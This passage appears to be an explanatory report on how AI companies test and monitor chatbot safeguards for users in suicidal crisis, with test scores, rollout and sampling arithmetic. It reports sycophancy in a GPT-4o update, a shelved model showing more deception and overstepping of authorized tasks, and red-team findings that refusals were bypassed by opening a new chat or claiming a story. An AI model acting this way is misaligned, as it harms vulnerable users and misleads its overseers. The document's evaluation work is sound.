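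Two people should make the decision within an hour, one of them with clinical training. If they disagree, the case should go to a named senior employee whose job isn't public relations or sales. Anyone who overrules a recommendation to report a user should sign a written explanation. This record would discourage the kind of interference the Tumbler Ridge families allege, and protect the company if such an allegation were false.

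Staff also need to know whom to call. The company should list police contacts for the places where most of its users live, and decide in advance how to reach the authorities elsewhere. An emergency call from an office in California will go to a California dispatcher, who may not be able to help quickly with a user in Canada.

The report should contain the relevant messages from both the user and the AI, with their times, the reviewers' reasons for reporting, and any evidence against their conclusion. For the man in the example, it should state that he has given no date and that nobody has confirmed he has a gun. It should leave out the rest of his medical history, except for anything the officers need to approach him safely.

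After the referral, the company should ask the police what they found and record the answer. If there was no threat, the user should be able to appeal any ban. If the company closes the user's account and the user appears to have opened another, a reviewer should check the new account the same day, since the user may still be planning an attack.

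## Testing safeguards before release and measuring them afterwards

The health app's referral procedure gives two people an hour to decide what to do about a flagged conversation, but they can't act on one the software didn't flag. The company therefore has to test its safeguards before releasing a new model or feature, and then measure how they perform with real users.

### Three ways to test a reply to someone in crisis

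The simplest test sends the model a single message, such as the question about sleeping tablets, and grades the reply. A company can run thousands of these in an evening. A multi-turn test runs for many messages, with a person or another model playing the user. The model being tested then has to connect the tablets with a remark about hopelessness ten messages earlier. Prefilling gives the new model a real conversation that had already become troubling and asks it to continue. The model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course.

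Anthropic published results for all three in December 2025. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.5 scored 30 to 55 points higher than Opus 4.1 on the other tests, but a company that ran only the single-message test would have concluded that the two were almost equally safe. The prefilled conversations came from older Claude models that had sometimes replied badly, so Opus 4.1's 36% on them doesn't mean that it failed in most ordinary chats. Opus 4.5 did better on the prefilled conversations than on the multi-turn test, perhaps because the multi-turn test also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and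 offers resources without being overbearing.

Anthropic ran a similar prefilled test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of conversations, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and its testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Optimizing for one of these scores can therefore make the product worse in another way.

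OpenAI measured its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in three ways. The results below are for suicide and self-harm.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 65% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired responses |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 91% compliant, up from 77% |

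The failure rate in the automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% drop, close to the estimate from real traffic. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so a difference of a few points between two models may depend on which clinicians graded the responses.

### What the newer system cards show

OpenAI now also tests models against simulated users who react to each reply, which can reveal problems that fixed conversations miss. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update to ChatGPT, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on fixed conversations about self-harm, almost the same as the 93.7% of the model it replaced. But with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke OpenAI's policy tripled.

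These scores are per reply, and a conversation contains many replies. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 51% chance of containing no violation at the old rate but only a 12% chance at the new one. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real percentages should both be higher. The tests are also deliberately hard and leave out the app's other safeguards.

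OpenAI released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. That is reasonable because tests built from past failures overstate the risk in ordinary use. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such tests as closer to a worst case and said live measurements were better at detecting changes in how people use the product.

However, a live experiment can miss a rare harm. Suppose a company gives each of two models to a million users, 1,500 people in each group show signs of suicidal planning, and the old model answers 1% of them badly. If the new model answers 1.5% of them badly, the number rises from 15 to about 22, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's explanation doesn't include the size of its experiment. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of evidence disagreed.

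OpenAI reported in its September card that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. Nineteen days later, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had configured wrongly. A deployer that chose a model partly for its health scores should check for such corrections.

OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers the simulated users and a newer test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and left out everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench.

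A deployer can't rely on these scores alone because its own system prompt and screens change what users get. It could copy VERA-MH, a method that Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health. One model plays a person who may be suicidal, a judge grades the conversations, and the results produce a rating. The health app's company should run such conversations through the finished app to also check whether the crisis banner appears.

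### Stop criteria, staged rollout and rollback

A stop criterion is a test result that the company has agreed will delay or cancel a release. Managers should set it before they see any scores, because a bad result is easier to excuse when the launch is a week away. The health app's company could hold back a new model if any reply in 2,000 test conversations gives a dangerous dose to a simulated user who has mentioned suicide, or if fewer than 95% of multi-turn conversations go well. It should also set a limit on refusals of harmless questions, because otherwise the team could pass the tests by making the model refuse nearly everything.

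A staged rollout gives the new version to a few users first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. This gives OpenAI time to notice technical faults and some kinds of misuse, but watching how staff at those organizations use the model is unlikely to show how it treats a lonely teenager. Starting with a random share of all users is better for that.

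Suppose 0.15% of the health app's users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and the app's new model mishandles 1 in 100 of them.

| Share of users in the first week | Users | Users showing signs | Chance that at least one gets a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 30 | 26% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 50% | 1 million | 1,500 | Almost 100% |

A week with no detected failures at 1% is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even at 10%, the company will notice the failure only if someone reads those 300 conversations.

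If an update goes wrong, a company can return users to the previous version with a rollback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began the rollback three days later and finished in about a day. According to the account OpenAI published that May, its tests and small-scale trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. Users' ratings were a poor safeguard in this case because people often like being agreed with.

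Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Shelving the earlier model therefore delayed a release by some weeks, and no user was exposed to the fault.

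SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that OpenAI fixed before launch. SecureBio received early versions of the model on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the external biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the model's failure to refuse on its own. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a new problem.

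A deployer can roll back only to a model that the developer still offers. Before each update, the health app's company should check that the current model will remain available, and staff should practice switching back so that they can do it outside working hours.

### Six measures to track after release

The health app's company could track the following six measures every month.

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
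|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Read a random sample of unflagged conversations | A small sample usually contains none |
| Precision of flags | Divide confirmed flags by all reviewed flags | Reviewers may simply agree with the software |
| Time to human review | Measure from the flag to the decision | An average hides the longest waits |
| Appeal reversals | Count successful appeals, and decide a sample of rejected ones again | A low rate may reflect careless appeals |
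| Handoffs completed | Divide the users who reached a person by those who asked or met a trigger | Counting only transfers leaves out people who never got one |
| Repeat offenders | Count banned people who return within 90 days | The company sees only those it catches |

The company can check whether reviewers use their own judgment by mixing 50 harmless conversations into their queue without telling them. If they confirm 10 of these as violations, the measured precision is higher than the true precision.

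The average review time can meet its target even when some people wait far too long. Suppose staff decide 285 of the crisis team's 300 weekly urgent cases in 15 minutes each and leave the other 15 for ten hours overnight. The average is 44 minutes, within the one-hour target, even though 15 people who may have been in danger waited until morning. The company should report the share of cases decided within an hour and the longest wait.

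Handoffs to a person have a similar problem, because the completion rate depends on which users are counted. If 900 users ask for a person but the software transfers only 800 and agents answer only 720, the completion rate is 80%. A company that counted only transferred users would report 90%.

Banned users who return with new accounts are the hardest group to count. OpenAI, for example, missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. The health app's staff could open 20 new accounts that imitate banned users and see how many the system catches. If it catches 12, or 60%, and it caught 9 real returning users that month, the true number was probably nearer 15. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only 20 test accounts, but it is better than assuming that 9 is the total.

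### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Suppose staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find no case of the harm they are looking for. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 5%

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. It can't rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, which would often produce the same result. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations read gives the approximate upper limit. The table assumes that each conversation takes two minutes to read.

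| Rate to rule out | Conversations with no case found | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

If readers find even one case in 3,000, the company can rule out only rates above about 1 in 630. This calculation assumes that readers recognize every case, which they won't.

The health app's detector for suicidal planning correctly flags 2,700 users a week and misses 300, but the company doesn't know how many it misses. Suppose each user has one conversation a week. If staff read 3,000 of the almost 2 million unflagged conversations and find no missed cases, the detector could still be missing as many as 2,000 users. The company therefore can't rule out recall as low as 57%, although the true figure is 90%.

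If staff read 30,000 and find 5 cases, the best estimate is about 330 missed users a week. The 95% range is roughly 110 to 780, which puts recall between 78% and 96%. One person could do this reading in 50 weeks at 20 hours a week, but the result would be an average for the year and might hide a recent decline.

The company can save effort by also sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes most failures to block content to classifiers that underestimated its severity, and such cases may well fall just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 conversations are in that range, and staff spend 67 hours reading 2,000 of them and find 24 cases. That suggests the classifier missed about 240 users in the range, and lowering the threshold would catch many of them. But this sample can't reveal distress that the classifier scores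 near zero, such as suicidal messages in a language it handles badly, so the company still needs the random sample.

Reading 30,000 health conversations that no software flagged is a real intrusion on users' privacy. The company should tell users about it, remove names before anyone reads the conversations, and choose the smallest sample that could inform a decision. Reviewers also need a way to send cases to the crisis team, because some users may still be in danger.

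### What outside tests have found

Outside testers can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, though many testers depend on AI companies for access or money. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users in or near crisis. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with clinical experts. According to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), AI companies scanned a week of users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which made the simulations more realistic.

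The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide when Transluce tested them through the API. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves. Apart from crisis banners, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the API. The health app's company therefore gets much the same model behavior as ChatGPT or Claude, but without the banners. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to release its tools publicly by the end of the year, so deployers may be able to run the same tests.

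A study from October was less encouraging. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in a test by Scale AI, an AI data company, leading models recognized the distress but offered no crisis resource in about 35% of conversations, and that the problem was worst in long ones. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes the same pattern. These results are compatible with Transluce's, because a sympathetic reply without a helpline does no obvious harm but doesn't connect the user with anyone. The health app's tests should score harmful replies and missing referrals separately.

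A crisis banner could fill that gap if it appeared reliably. One consumer health chatbot showed its banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a collection of published tests on another app's website.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates Claude's overall risk as moderate. Testers used the website and mobile app between January and February 25, 2026, with accounts that claimed to belong to adults but represented 13- to 17-year-olds. Within a conversation, Claude showed crisis resources and did not give in when testers pushed back. But when Claude refused to give detailed information about harmful substances to testers who had mentioned suicidal thoughts, they could get it by opening a new chat, even with Claude's memory feature on. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when testers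 said it was for a story.

Common Sense Media's *Claude*, a summary of the same assessment, adds that Claude kept talking to testers despite substantial evidence that they were teenagers. Either Anthropic's classifiers for underage users missed the testers or the review came too late to affect their chats. The assessment covers models from early 2026 and can't show how often real teenagers run into these problems. Any company can easily check the main finding on its own product by having a tester mention suicidal thoughts, open a new chat and ask about tablets.

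Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) reports in *JMIR Mental Health* that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of distress poorly and relied on formulaic replies. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) called these signs "missed breadcrumbs". GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) covers a *Nature Medicine* study of 810 conversations that found chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities.

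For a health app, wrong medical answers matter as much as crisis replies. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians rated 888 answers to patients' questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. Newer models may do better, but deployers could use the same method, since the study needed only 222 questions. The article also discusses a review of 119 papers on mental health harms from chatbots, which found that it remains unclear how often several well-known problems occur and how they affect users.

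Some evaluators also work for the companies whose models they test. Mpathic makes a test in which psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that leading labs pay the company to help improve their models. These contracts don't make the test wrong, but readers should look for results from evaluators without them.

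### What companies publish and what is missing

Outsiders can't estimate real-world failure rates because only the companies have the data. Anthropic (2025) launched a Transparency Hub with figures on bans, appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests. OpenAI's main transparency page covers government requests and child safety reports, and links to its EU reports. These figures show how much the companies do, but they don't measure how well the safeguards work, which a parent or regulator would want to know.

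| What a reader would ask | What companies have published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a user in crisis get a bad reply? | Scores on hard tests; OpenAI's 65% reduction | The rate in real conversations |
| How many people at risk does the software miss? | Estimates of how many users show signs | Recall, with the size of the sample behind it |
| How many flags are wrong? | False alarm rates for some weapons classifiers | Precision for self-harm and violence |
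| How long do urgent cases wait? | OpenAI's one-hour aim for Trusted Contact | Actual times, including nights |
| How many bans are wrong? | Anthropic's appeals and reversals | Rechecks of rejected appeals and unappealed bans |
| Do people reach help? | Descriptions of banners and alerts | The share who contact a helpline or a person |
| Do banned users return? | Individual cases | An estimated rate of return |

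Companies can object that abusers would learn from these numbers. That objection is sound for weapons detection, and a company could give those figures to an auditor instead. It is much weaker for self-harm, where few people would misuse knowing that a banner appears 85% of the time. Differences in how companies measure these things are a better reason for caution, because the most honest company might look the worst.

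### The legal risk of claiming too much

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts on October 14, 2026. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and emphasize those made to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", and allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The states cite whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers.

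OpenAI's best defense may be its own technical documents. In October 2025 it acknowledged that its models may "in some rare cases" not behave as intended, and it states in its system cards that the test scores don't represent ordinary use. But parents are much more likely to read an advertisement or an app store's age rating than a system card, which weakens this defense. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's claims were misleading.

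Any company can reduce this risk by claiming only what it has measured. If the health app's company has read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed crises, it still can't advertise that "our app recognizes users in crisis", because its detector might be missing two in five of them. It could write: "In November 2026, we tested the app in 500 simulated conversations about suicide. It showed a crisis line in 470." This is weaker advertising, but the company could defend it in court. The company should also date the claim and withdraw it when the model changes.

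### Whether outside auditors will check consumer safeguards

The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. The agreement is voluntary, and it is unclear whether the auditors will examine consumer safeguards such as responses to users in crisis, age checks and appeals. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are set.

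The audits that EU law will require of ChatGPT may come closer, because the Digital Services Act makes the largest services assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and an auditor could read that designation narrowly and spend little time on private conversations.

An audit of consumer safeguards would be worth little if the company chose the evidence. The auditor should draw a random sample of unflagged conversations itself, under strict privacy rules, and have its own clinicians read them. It should also submit a few urgent test cases at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the staff, and time the response.
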